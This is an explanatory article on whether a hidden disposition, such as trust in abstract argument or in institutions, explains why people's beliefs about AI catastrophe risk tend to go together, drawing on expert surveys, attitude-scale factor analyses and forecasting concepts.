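# Hidden dispositions proposed to explain why beliefs about AI risk go together

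## What would a hidden disposition explain about AI risk beliefs?

Researchers, forecasters and commentators disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take control of its future. They often summarise their views as a P(doom), the informal name for the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact definition and the estimates vary between studies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, all prominent in AI research or the debate about its dangers. People who give high estimates are on the "concerned" side and those who give low ones are on the "sceptical" side, although a sceptic may still think the risk deserves action.

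Each estimate of AI risk depends on answers to several narrower questions. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together in 2023, traced much of their disagreement to four cruxes: how long it will take until AI far exceeds humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

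People who give a worrying answer to one question about AI risk tend to give worrying answers to the others, even though the questions seem to call for different specialists. The speed of progress in computing has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to kill people in remote places, and a person could sensibly expect powerful AI soon, think it easy to control, and have a low opinion of governments. One proposed explanation for the pattern is a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency, such as caution or trust, that exists apart from any view about AI and shifts all of a person's answers in the same direction.

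Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a pattern of this kind among 111 AI professionals, most of them academics, who rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Agreement that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to worry about also correlated strongly with other beliefs. Field describes two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The sample is small, though, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. It also includes about ten safety researchers, many of them from a single fellowship, whose average agreement that an off switch would always work was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with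 2.93 for the academics. Pooling two groups with such different averages can produce a correlation even if none exists within either group. None of the nine statements covered how well society would cope.

Even a mild tendency to give higher or lower probabilities can produce a large disagreement about an outcome that requires several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and one person gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 60%. Both consider every step more likely than not, but multiplying the six probabilities gives 53% for the first person and under 5% for the second.

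This also affects how one should pool opinions. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates collected estimates from 42 respondents for a six-step argument based on one by Joe Carlsmith, then built thousands of synthetic forecasts by drawing the estimate for each step at random from the respondents. Mixing different people's answers in this way erases any tendency for a person to answer high or low throughout. In the two-person example, the average of the people's own totals is 29%, but the average after mixing their answers is 18%.

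Bates also found that experts and non-experts in the survey differed substantially on only one step, whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI. The non-experts gave roughly even odds, while the experts put the chance of failure at about three in four. A general disposition that shifted every answer should have produced differences at the other steps as well. However, expertise is a poor measure of concern, so this finding is a reason for caution about the puzzle but hardly refutes it.

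### Three explanations

The first explanation is that two beliefs have a common cause in the person, which makes them correlate even though neither influences the other. For example, a woman who gives great weight to theoretical arguments might be convinced by the argument for rapid AI progress and, separately, by the argument that AI systems will acquire dangerous goals. If new evidence persuaded her that powerful AI was a century away, her view of how AI systems acquire goals could stay the same.

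The common cause of these beliefs could be what people have read rather than a disposition. In Field's survey, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on) were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in that answer. There was a larger contrast between people who were familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and those who were less familiar with it. Of the first group, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the second. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. It is just as possible that worried people seek out that literature, and a survey taken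 at one moment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In belief-to-belief inference, a person holds one belief because another supports it. Someone who expects AGI within five years has reason to expect trouble controlling it, since researchers would have little time to solve the technical problems, and reason to expect society to respond poorly, since legislatures move slowly. This explains why the beliefs go together without assuming an underlying character trait.

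Formal models of the risk raise the same issue. Some treat humanity's protections as layers, like slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster happens only if the holes in every layer line up. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers in one such model are structurally related, and that someone with no evidence either way should therefore assign doom a higher probability than a first look suggests. If Grossi is right, a forecaster who treats the layers as unrelated is making a mistake, and careful reasoning would produce some correlation between answers.

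Whole positions in the debate are connected in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description gives some reason to accept the prediction, which in turn supports the prescription. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses why it is so hard to find a middle ground between this position and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. One possible reason is that the claims within each position support one another, so half of them would lack support without the other half.

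The remaining explanation is that people learn a package of views from their group. A newcomer to a research community or an online forum hears from the same respected people that timelines are short, control is difficult and institutions are weak, and may adopt all three views without inferring one from another. The Forecasting Research Institute project provides some indirect support for this idea, because whether participants' own peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both camps. The organisers thought participants were more likely to treat such a change as a sign of new evidence than to simply conform, but they had not separated the two possibilities.

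### The one-factor model

Psychologists have a standard way to make the common-cause explanation precise. They treat the disposition as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from the pattern of several measured answers. The simplest version has a single latent variable, or factor:

answer *i* = loading *i* × disposition + remainder *i*

The loading is how strongly one answer depends on the disposition. The remainder is everything else that affects that answer, such as what the person has read on the question or how they understood its wording. Researchers first standardise the answers to each question, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They put the disposition on the same scale. They then assume that the remainders are uncorrelated with the disposition and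 with each other.

It follows that the correlation between two answers equals the product of their loadings. The correlation between two standardised quantities is the average of their product across people. Multiplying the equations for the two answers gives four terms. Three contain a remainder and average to zero. The fourth is loading 1 × loading 2 × disposition squared, which averages to loading 1 × loading 2 because the square of a standardised disposition averages 1.

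If a question about timelines has a loading of 0.8 on the disposition and a question about control has a loading of 0.7, the two answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The disposition would account for 64% of the variance in the first answer (0.8 squared) and 49% in the second. A third question, about society's response, with a loading of only 0.3 should correlate at 0.24 with the timelines answer and 0.21 with the control answer. A small survey could miss correlations this weak, even though the same disposition influences all three answers.

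Real correlations in this area can be well below 0.56. Field's diagram of linked beliefs includes any correlation of 0.25 or more. If two answers correlate at 0.25 and have equal loadings on the disposition, each loading is 0.5, and the disposition accounts for only a quarter of the variation in each answer.

The model also allows the disposition to have no effect on some beliefs. Field reports that one statement, that some AIs may be moral patients whose welfare matters, correlated minimally with the other beliefs, which in the model means a loading near zero. This would count against a very broad disposition, such as a readiness to accept any strange-sounding claim about AI, because that should raise agreement with the moral claim too. The evidence is less clear than the minimal correlation suggests, since the safety researchers averaged 4.29 on this statement and the academics 3.29.

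A correlation of 0.56 between beliefs about timelines and beliefs about control would also appear if there were no hidden disposition and beliefs about timelines influenced beliefs about control with that strength. Researchers therefore need more than correlations to distinguish the two explanations. A factor estimated only from questions about AI may also be just a general attitude to AI. To call it caution or trust, a researcher has to measure caution or trust separately, with questions that do not mention AI, and show that it correlates with the answers to the AI questions.

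### Probability, feeling and policy preference

Studies of "concern about AI" often mix people's estimates of how likely harm is with their feelings about AI and their policy preferences. A disposition can affect one of these without affecting the others.

Two hypothetical engineers both put P(doom), the chance of an AI catastrophe, at 5% and feel equally uneasy about it. They must choose between building a system now and delaying it. Building now brings a gain of 100 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it does not, while delay brings a certain gain of 40. The expected value of building is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, slightly better than delay. The first engineer is indifferent to risk and builds. The second is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a safer option to a gamble with the same or a higher expected value, and she delays. In a survey, they would disagree sharply about policy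 despite giving the same P(doom).

People combine these answers in ways that a single scale of concern would hide. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, had mentioned risks of about 10–25% and were still pressing ahead with development in early 2025. They may have had commercial reasons or thought that others would build the technology anyway, so their conduct alone does not reveal a taste for risk. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements, since the two percentages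 add up to 120.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports separate answers on the probability of AI existential risk, confidence in that estimate, and whether the risk should be a global priority. Among the 89 people who completed both polls at a Harvard event, the average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer on priority was "strongly agree" both times, though agreement rose somewhat across the group. These people chose to attend, so their answers are no guide to opinion in general, but they illustrate how people who have reached the top of a policy scale can keep changing their probability estimates while their policy answers stay the same.

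The separation also appears in the general public, at least for a wide range of AI scenarios. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, a representative German sample rated how likely, how risky and how beneficial such scenarios were, and the likelihood ratings had little or no correlation with the risk or benefit ratings. A trait that makes AI feel threatening might therefore not affect people's forecasts.

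People can also see both high risks and high benefits in AI, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. In their own survey of 4,260 AI researchers, from the summer of 2024, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. That 3% does not imply a low P(doom), because the question was about the greatest worry, not a probability. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still write "misinformation".

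### Six candidates

Six dispositions recur as possible common causes, and each could reach several cruxes at once:

- Trust in abstract argument: a person who gives weight to long chains of reasoning without a track record may accept the theoretical cases for rapid progress, dangerous goals and failing safeguards alike.
- Technology optimism: a person who expects new technologies to do more good than harm may assume that engineers will make AI controllable and that society will adapt to it.
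- Risk aversion: a cautious person may dwell on the worst plausible answer to every crux, although caution in the strict sense changes choices and not estimates.
- Trust in institutions: a person who trusts companies, scientists and regulators may expect careful testing inside the laboratories and a competent response outside them.
- Personality: a broad trait such as openness to experience or a tendency to anxiety may make unfamiliar futures easier to imagine, or threats more vivid, whatever the particular question.
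- Political outlook: an ideology brings ready-made views of business, government and expertise, which may shape expectations about who will control AI and whether anyone will restrain them.

The last of these has little initial support in the United States. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that AI was not a polarised issue, although partisans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, found that views of AI scientists were less politicised than views of climate scientists, but more negative. Both studies concern the public's general attitudes, not how experts answer the cruxes.

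The candidate dispositions also predict different loadings. Trust in institutions should matter a good deal for people's expectations about society's response, but there is no obvious way for it to affect their timelines. An optimist about technology might well expect AI to advance quickly, as the concerned side usually does, and to be easy to control, as sceptics usually do. If technology optimism were the main disposition, short timelines would tend to go with confidence about control, which is the opposite of the pattern that needs explaining.

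## Do questionnaires find one dimension of concern about AI or several?

If a single disposition lies behind people's views of AI, roughly one number per person should be enough to summarize their answers to many different questions. Psychologists have looked for such a number among the general public with attitude scales, which are lists of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most of the statements are about whether AI is good or bad, and very few mention catastrophe, so the results are evidence about general attitudes to AI rather than P(doom). Many of the samples are made up of students or paid online survey takers.

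### How researchers build a scale

The ATTARI-12 scale is a typical example. For *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) wrote 24 statements and removed those that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar in wording, which left 12. Four concern what people think of AI ("AI will make this world a better place"), four what they feel ("I am afraid of AI") and four what they would do ("I want to use technologies that rely on AI"). Half the statements in each group are favourable to AI and half are hostile. Researchers reverse the scores on the hostile statements, turning a 5 into a 1, so that a high average means a favourable attitude.

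The next step is factor analysis, and in the exploratory version the researcher does not fix the number of factors in advance. The software finds the factor that accounts for the most correlation between answers, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. To decide how many factors to keep, many researchers run the same procedure on random numbers and keep only the factors that explain more than those found in the random numbers. They then "rotate" the solution, re-expressing it so that each statement depends mainly on one factor. Rotation makes the factors easier to name but does not change how well they reproduce the data.

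In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the factors beforehand and checks how well they reproduce the answers, ideally with different people. A one-factor model of 12 statements uses 24 numbers (a loading and a remainder for each statement) to reproduce 78 (the variance of each answer and the covariance of each pair). The difference, 54, is the model's degrees of freedom. A common measure of misfit is the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

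RMSEA = √[(chi-square − degrees of freedom) ÷ (degrees of freedom × (sample size − 1))]

Chi-square measures the gap between the model and the data. If the model were correct, chi-square would be close to the degrees of freedom and the RMSEA close to zero. Researchers usually want an RMSEA below 0.08. They also report the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with one in which no answers correlate. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and 0.90 is a common minimum.

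A scale can be reliable and still measure more than one dimension. Researchers usually measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items, and they generally accept 0.70 or more. Suppose a scale has 12 items in two sets of six, where items correlate at 0.5 within each set and not at all across the sets. The average correlation is 0.23, and alpha is 12 × 0.23 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.23), or about 0.78, which is high enough to be accepted even though the scale measures two unrelated things.

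Even a factor that fits well does little to show that beliefs have a common cause, because beliefs that influence one another can also produce one. So can statements that repeat the same idea. "AI will make this world a better place" and "AI offers solutions to many world problems" would correlate in almost any group, because they mean much the same thing. People who build scales look for statements like these and drop those that do not fit, whereas the cruxes of AI risk concern quite different subjects. Finding one dimension on an attitude scale is therefore weak evidence that one dimension underlies the cruxes.

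### Why one scale has one factor and another has two

Stein and colleagues describe ATTARI-12 as essentially one-dimensional, but a plain one-factor model fitted poorly among the 490 Americans in their first study, with a CFI of 0.85 and an RMSEA of 0.15. Adding separate factors for thoughts and feelings barely helped. Adding a wording factor for the six hostile statements raised the CFI to 0.98 and cut the RMSEA to 0.06 (the figure in the results table; the text gives 0.03). The general factor accounted for 79% of the answers' shared variation and the wording factor for 21%. Scores for the general attitude were also fairly stable, correlating at 0.80 when 150 German students took the test twice, about a month apart.

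Other researchers, using translations of the same 12 statements, have preferred two factors. Fujikawa, Mori and colleagues surveyed 326 medical students and residents for *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the half of the sample used for confirmatory analysis, a two-factor model fit better (CFI 0.91) than a one-factor model (0.80). All the hostile statements belonged to one factor and all the favourable ones to the other. Li, Chong and colleagues found the same division among 920 Chinese undergraduates in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026).

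Li and colleagues also tried a model with separate factors for thinking, feeling and doing, but it could not distinguish them because their estimated correlations approached or exceeded 1. When people respond to the "thinking" statements in ATTARI-12, they judge AI, for example whether its disadvantages outweigh its advantages, but they don't estimate how likely anything is. The result therefore doesn't show that people's probability estimates follow their feelings.

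Agreement bias could explain why hostile and favourable statements form separate factors. Some people agree readily with almost any statement, which makes them look favourable on half the items and hostile on the other half. Suppose that favourable statements load 0.7 on a single attitude, hostile ones load −0.7, and both load 0.4 on a general readiness to agree. Two favourable statements then correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. A favourable and a hostile statement correlate at −0.49 + 0.16 = −0.33, or 0.33 after reverse scoring. Factor analysis would find two factors correlating at 0.33 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.51, despite the single attitude. In the confirmatory analysis, the two factors correlated at 0.47 in one half of the Chinese sample and 0.61 in the other.

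Li and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation, in which students organise their views of AI around positive and negative emotion. The Japanese loadings fit better with an explanation based on how the items are worded. "I prefer technologies that do not feature AI" and "I would rather choose a technology with AI than one without it" are nearly exact opposites, yet they belong to different factors. Fujikawa and colleagues named the hostile factor "AI anxiety and aversion", but "I am afraid of AI" had the weakest loading on it, at 0.30. The strongest loading, at 0.78, was for a judgement rather than an emotion, "AI creates problems rather than solving them".

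The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, has 20 items designed to form two factors. Twelve items are positive, such as one about new economic opportunities, and eight are negative, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" (quoted in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*). An early sample had only 100 people, according to *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on 644 people recruited through social networks. A one-factor model fitted very badly, with a CFI of 0.63 and an RMSEA of 0.138 (calculated with the formula above from a chi-square of 2,250.8 on 170 degrees of freedom). The original two-factor model was also unsatisfactory,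 with a CFI of 0.85. It reached 0.93 only after the researchers dropped four weak items and allowed three pairs of items to correlate beyond what their factor explained.

Choosing different items can also turn two factors into one. Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, began with four statements about benefits and future use and a fifth that read "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". Among 230 British adults, the fifth statement's correlations with the others were only 0.15 to 0.34 after reverse scoring, and the analysis produced two factors. After Grassini removed it, the other four formed a single factor, with an alpha of 0.90 and, among 300 Americans, a CFI of 0.999. This was a sensible way to make a short scale of general attitude, but it left no statement about danger to people.

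| Scale and sample | Items | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| ATTARI-12, 490 US online participants | 12 | One general factor, plus one for hostile wording |
| ATTARI-12, 326 Japanese medical trainees | 12 | Two, favourable and hostile |
| ATTARI-12, 920 Chinese undergraduates | 12 | Two, favourable and hostile |
| General Attitudes scale, 644 people in Spain | 16 of the original 20 | Two, positive and negative |
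| ATAI, 461 people in Germany, 413 in China, 84 in the UK | 5 | Two, acceptance and fear |
| AIAS-4, 230 UK and 300 US adults | 4 of the original 5 | One |

### Are fear and hope opposites?

Stein and colleagues argue that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of one spectrum. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) treats ambivalence as a real feature of public opinion that a general scale should capture. In the Spanish study, the positive and negative subscales correlated at 0.48, with both scored so that higher meant more favourable. If the subscales measured perfect opposites, the correlation would be close to 1, but the example of agreement bias shows that a single attitude could also produce a correlation of about 0.5.

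In the raw Japanese answers, many trainees apparently both welcomed AI and feared it. Of the 326 trainees, 292 agreed that they looked forward to future AI developments and 170 agreed that they were afraid of AI, so at least 136 (42%) agreed with both statements. Agreement bias is a poor explanation for this overlap, because only 13% of the trainees said they had strong negative emotions about AI, and only 8% said it had more disadvantages than advantages.

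Among the Americans in the original study, "I am afraid of AI" also had the lowest loading on the general factor, at 0.48, so general attitude accounted for only about 23% of the variation in fear. Overall attitudes toward AI may well fall on a single dimension from negative to positive, but fear is only loosely related to it. Researchers trying to explain worry about AI therefore can't assume that a low ATTARI-12 score measures it.

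### Where catastrophe fits

None of the 12 ATTARI statements mentions catastrophe. A nine-item scale published in 2025 by members of the same team is even further from the subject, as it covers AI in work, healthcare and education (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*). The 36 items of the Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale concern AI in lending, recruitment and medicine. *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence* describes the scale's four dimensions as recognition, recommendation, decision-making and prediction. Respondents might be asked, for example, how threatening it is for AI to detect a borrower's risk of default. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found artificial general intelligence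 almost absent from the empirical ones.

The five-item ATAI scale (Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence) is an exception, because it includes the statement "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". This item loads on a fear factor with "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses". In the original samples, which were mostly students, the humankind item had loadings of 0.64 in Germany, 0.69 in China and 0.70 in the UK. The job-loss item had lower loadings of 0.42, 0.23 and 0.29, respectively.

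Multiplying the loadings gives the correlations that the model implies. In all three countries, belief that AI will destroy humankind should correlate much more strongly with fear of AI (about 0.53 to 0.57) than with expecting job losses (0.16 to 0.27). The Chinese figures are rough because the two-factor model fitted badly there, with an RMSEA of 0.20. People who don't fear AI may still expect it to destroy jobs because they think it will be useful to employers.

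Everyday worries about AI tend to go together. The AI Anxiety Scale has 21 items and four factors: learning, job replacement, "sociotechnical blindness" (roughly, worry that overlooks the people who build and run AI) and "AI configuration" (unease about humanlike machines). All the items express anxiety, so the four factors cannot come from mixing favourable and hostile wording. But *Curriculum satisfaction and pre-service teachers’ social–emotional competencies* gives an overall alpha of 0.964, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.56. Different worries can form separate factors and still reflect a strong general tendency to be anxious about AI.

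No scale discussed here includes both a statement about human extinction and a set of statements about algorithmic bias, privacy and jobs. ATAI has only one item about catastrophe and one about jobs, so its results can suggest that the two kinds of concern are separate dimensions, but establishing this would take several items of each kind.

### Field's survey of experts

The 111 AI professionals in the survey described earlier answered questions much closer to the cruxes. Field based the survey's nine statements on transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers. A language model extracted the main objections to worrying about AI, and Field turned the most common ones into statements.

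Field's "controllable tool" outlook consists of the three correlated sceptical statements, about goals, off switches and overstated risks. The "uncontrollable agent" outlook combines the belief that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Both outlooks were related to how soon respondents thought people should build AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the off-switch statement, compared with 1.8 for those who thought it should never be built. Because this question was about when AGI should be built, the answers do not show that beliefs about control are related to when people expect AGI.

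This survey has the same wording problem as the public scales. Agreement expresses scepticism on all three "tool" statements and concern on both "agent" statements. A tendency to agree regardless of content would strengthen the correlations within each set and weaken those between the sets. Field did not report a factor analysis, so there are no loadings or measures of fit to show whether the two outlooks are opposite ends of one dimension.

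Field's clusters are groups of statements, not of respondents. Height and weight correlate in an ordinary crowd, where people vary smoothly from small to large, and also in a room full of jockeys and basketball players, who form two distinct types. A single factor describes the crowd, while two clusters of people describe the room. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at how individuals are distributed, not only at which measurements correlate.

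The published figures do not show whether experts fall into two camps. On a five-point scale, their answers on whether people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. An even split between the two extremes would give a standard deviation of 2, so the experts were not divided into total believers and total sceptics. They could still form two moderate camps, centred on 2 and 4.

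Pooling the safety researchers, about 9% of respondents, with the academics could by itself produce a correlation of roughly 0.15 between answers about the off switch and answers about whether others overstate the risks. The safety researchers' averages were 1.64 points lower than the academics' on the first question and 1.70 points lower on the second. If the two answers were unrelated both among safety researchers and among everyone else, and everyone else answered like the academics, the correlation would be 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.64 × 1.70 ÷ (1.32 × 1.19), where the last two numbers are the standard deviations of the answers. Field's threshold for a link was 0.25, so pooling could account for a good part of a weak link but not all of it.

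Familiarity with the safety literature could also explain why these beliefs go together, without a hidden disposition. It was lowest among the least concerned respondents. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. A person who reads an introduction to AI safety may meet the arguments about goals, off switches and catastrophe together, and accept all of them without being unusually cautious or unusually trusting of abstract argument.

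The measured correlations with familiarity are too weak for familiarity alone to explain why sceptical beliefs go together. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that others overstate the risks. If it correlated equally strongly with another sceptical belief, it would add only 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.05, to the correlation between the two beliefs. One question about one technical term is a crude measure of what someone has read, but even if the true correlations were twice as large, familiarity would add about 0.21, still below Field's threshold for a link.

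Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the statements before and after reading a randomly assigned text. The text was either a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. One might expect a larger shift if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, and a text that takes less than five minutes to read gives people little familiarity with a field.

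The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, so a sceptic could say they worry because they know less about how current systems work. Field did not measure caution, trust or any other disposition separately from views on AI, so the survey cannot show whether people with the same reading and technical background would still differ in their views on AI.

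## What does it mean to trust an abstract argument over a track record?

Trust in abstract argument is the weight a person gives to a conclusion reached by several steps of reasoning when no observed case confirms it. Two people who differ in this trust can read the same argument about AI risk, find no mistake in it, and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Nobody has yet seen what an AI far more capable than humans in every domain would do. Experiments on existing systems can test parts of the case for worry, but applying their results to much more capable systems still depends on reasoning.

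The definition requires that no case has been observed. An engineer's calculation of whether a bridge will stand also has many steps, but believing it takes no special trust in argument, because other engineers have used the same formulas on bridges that stood or fell.

This trust is different from intelligence. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic rewriting of ancient history. The book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle only by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. He decided that he could not judge arguments in that field and should accept what the professors thought. Alexander could still follow Velikovsky's reasoning, but he stopped treating it as evidence.

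Intelligence may still affect how much people trust arguments. The people Alexander knows who take ideas most seriously are also among the cleverest, and he suspects this is because they have rarely been harmed by believing persuasive nonsense. Someone who can be talked into anything is better off rejecting every strange conclusion. These are one writer's impressions of his acquaintances, but they suggest that a study of this disposition should measure reasoning ability separately.

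Enjoying abstract ideas is different from trusting an abstract argument over a track record. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes his own one-factor theory: the informal intellectual circles he has liked best, such as the online "rationalist" community, have an unusually high taste for abstraction. He shares this taste, but his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people in them rely on abstractions they have not tested enough. Hanson and the people he criticises would both score high on a questionnaire that measured only enjoyment of abstract ideas.

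### Inside and outside views

Psychologists have a related distinction, which began with a failed school textbook. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a course on judgment and decision making. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team members' private estimates of the time they needed to finish centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, and nobody ever used it.

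The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of its own case. Fox's answer gave the outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurs among them. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and adjusting for what is unusual about the case. He also calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and says the method gives a rough indication "if the reference class is properly chosen".

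The inside view can rest on experience instead of abstract argument. Kahneman's team extrapolated from the time it had taken to write a couple of chapters, though that was too little experience to go on. An outside view can be highly abstract if its "similar cases" share little except a concept such as "technological revolution".

The best examples of the outside view come from fields with many comparable cases. Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects, and planners have used it for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. According to *The outside view*, forecasts of demand for rail projects are typically 51% too high. Such projects fit the account in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which the inside view makes forecasts too optimistic. Detailed reasoning about AI more often makes people pessimistic, so the finding about planners doesn't show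 which way an inside view of AI is likely to err.

In discussions of AI, "outside view" has come to mean much more than a base rate. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists other things people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a large group, averaging several methods, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines is on both his "outside" list and his "inside" list. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class. He worries that the shared name leads people to trust the other methods as they trust reference classes, without similar evidence that they work, and he wants people to drop the term and name their method.

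Some readers thought this went too far. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word. Another commenter saw a real difference between the two lists, in that people taking the outside view look for patterns while people taking the inside view reason about mechanisms. Even if that is right, a survey question about "the outside view" would group someone who has a dataset of past forecasts with someone who finds the subject weird.

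Preferring a track record to an abstract argument may also involve two dispositions. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* (2024) separates a demand for empirical evidence or proofs from a preference for broad reference classes, which its author finds even among people who take abstract arguments seriously. These are the author's impressions from reading the literature, so the two may still usually go together.

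### Sequence and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a distinction closer to the disposition itself in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A person using sequence thinking makes a best guess on each of several questions, combines the guesses in one model and accepts the result. Someone using cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

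Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards colonising space. His sequence thinker cuts the estimated value of the space charity by 95% for speculative assumptions, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such charities. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the space charity still wins because the thinker started with an enormous value for space colonisation. The cluster thinker considers the same facts but limits how much the speculative calculation can influence the decision, however large its result, and chooses vaccination because the more reliable perspectives favour it.

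Cluster thinking is a way of making decisions, though, and does not automatically make speculative probabilities tiny. A cluster thinker could put P(doom), here the chance that AI causes human extinction, at 20% and still decline to reorganise a career around it because the estimate is so uncertain. Trust in abstract argument, as defined here, affects how high someone's P(doom) is in the first place.

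The weight a person gives to an argument can also change. Karnofsky says he at first resisted several ideas, including some views about global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He took them more seriously after learning how much work had gone into them. He generally advises anyone trying to persuade him to reduce the uncertainty in an argument, since showing that it has no obvious flaw is not enough. Two people may therefore weigh an argument differently because they know different things about how well others have checked it. A lasting disposition would leave a difference even when they knew the same things.

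### A small difference that multiplies

Suppose a person's estimate on each crux is a weighted average of the argument's figure and a base rate of 5%:

estimate = *w* × argument's figure + (1 − *w*) × 5%

The weight *w* measures how much the person trusts abstract argument. At *w* = 1 the person accepts the argument's figure, and at *w* = 0 ignores it. The table applies the formula to three invented steps towards catastrophe. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

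| Step | Argument's figure | Estimate at *w* = 0.8 | Estimate at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds human abilities | 80% | 65% | 20% |
| It acquires dangerous goals | 70% | 57% | 18% |
| Society fails to contain it | 60% | 49% | 16% |
| All three | 34% | 18% | 0.6% |

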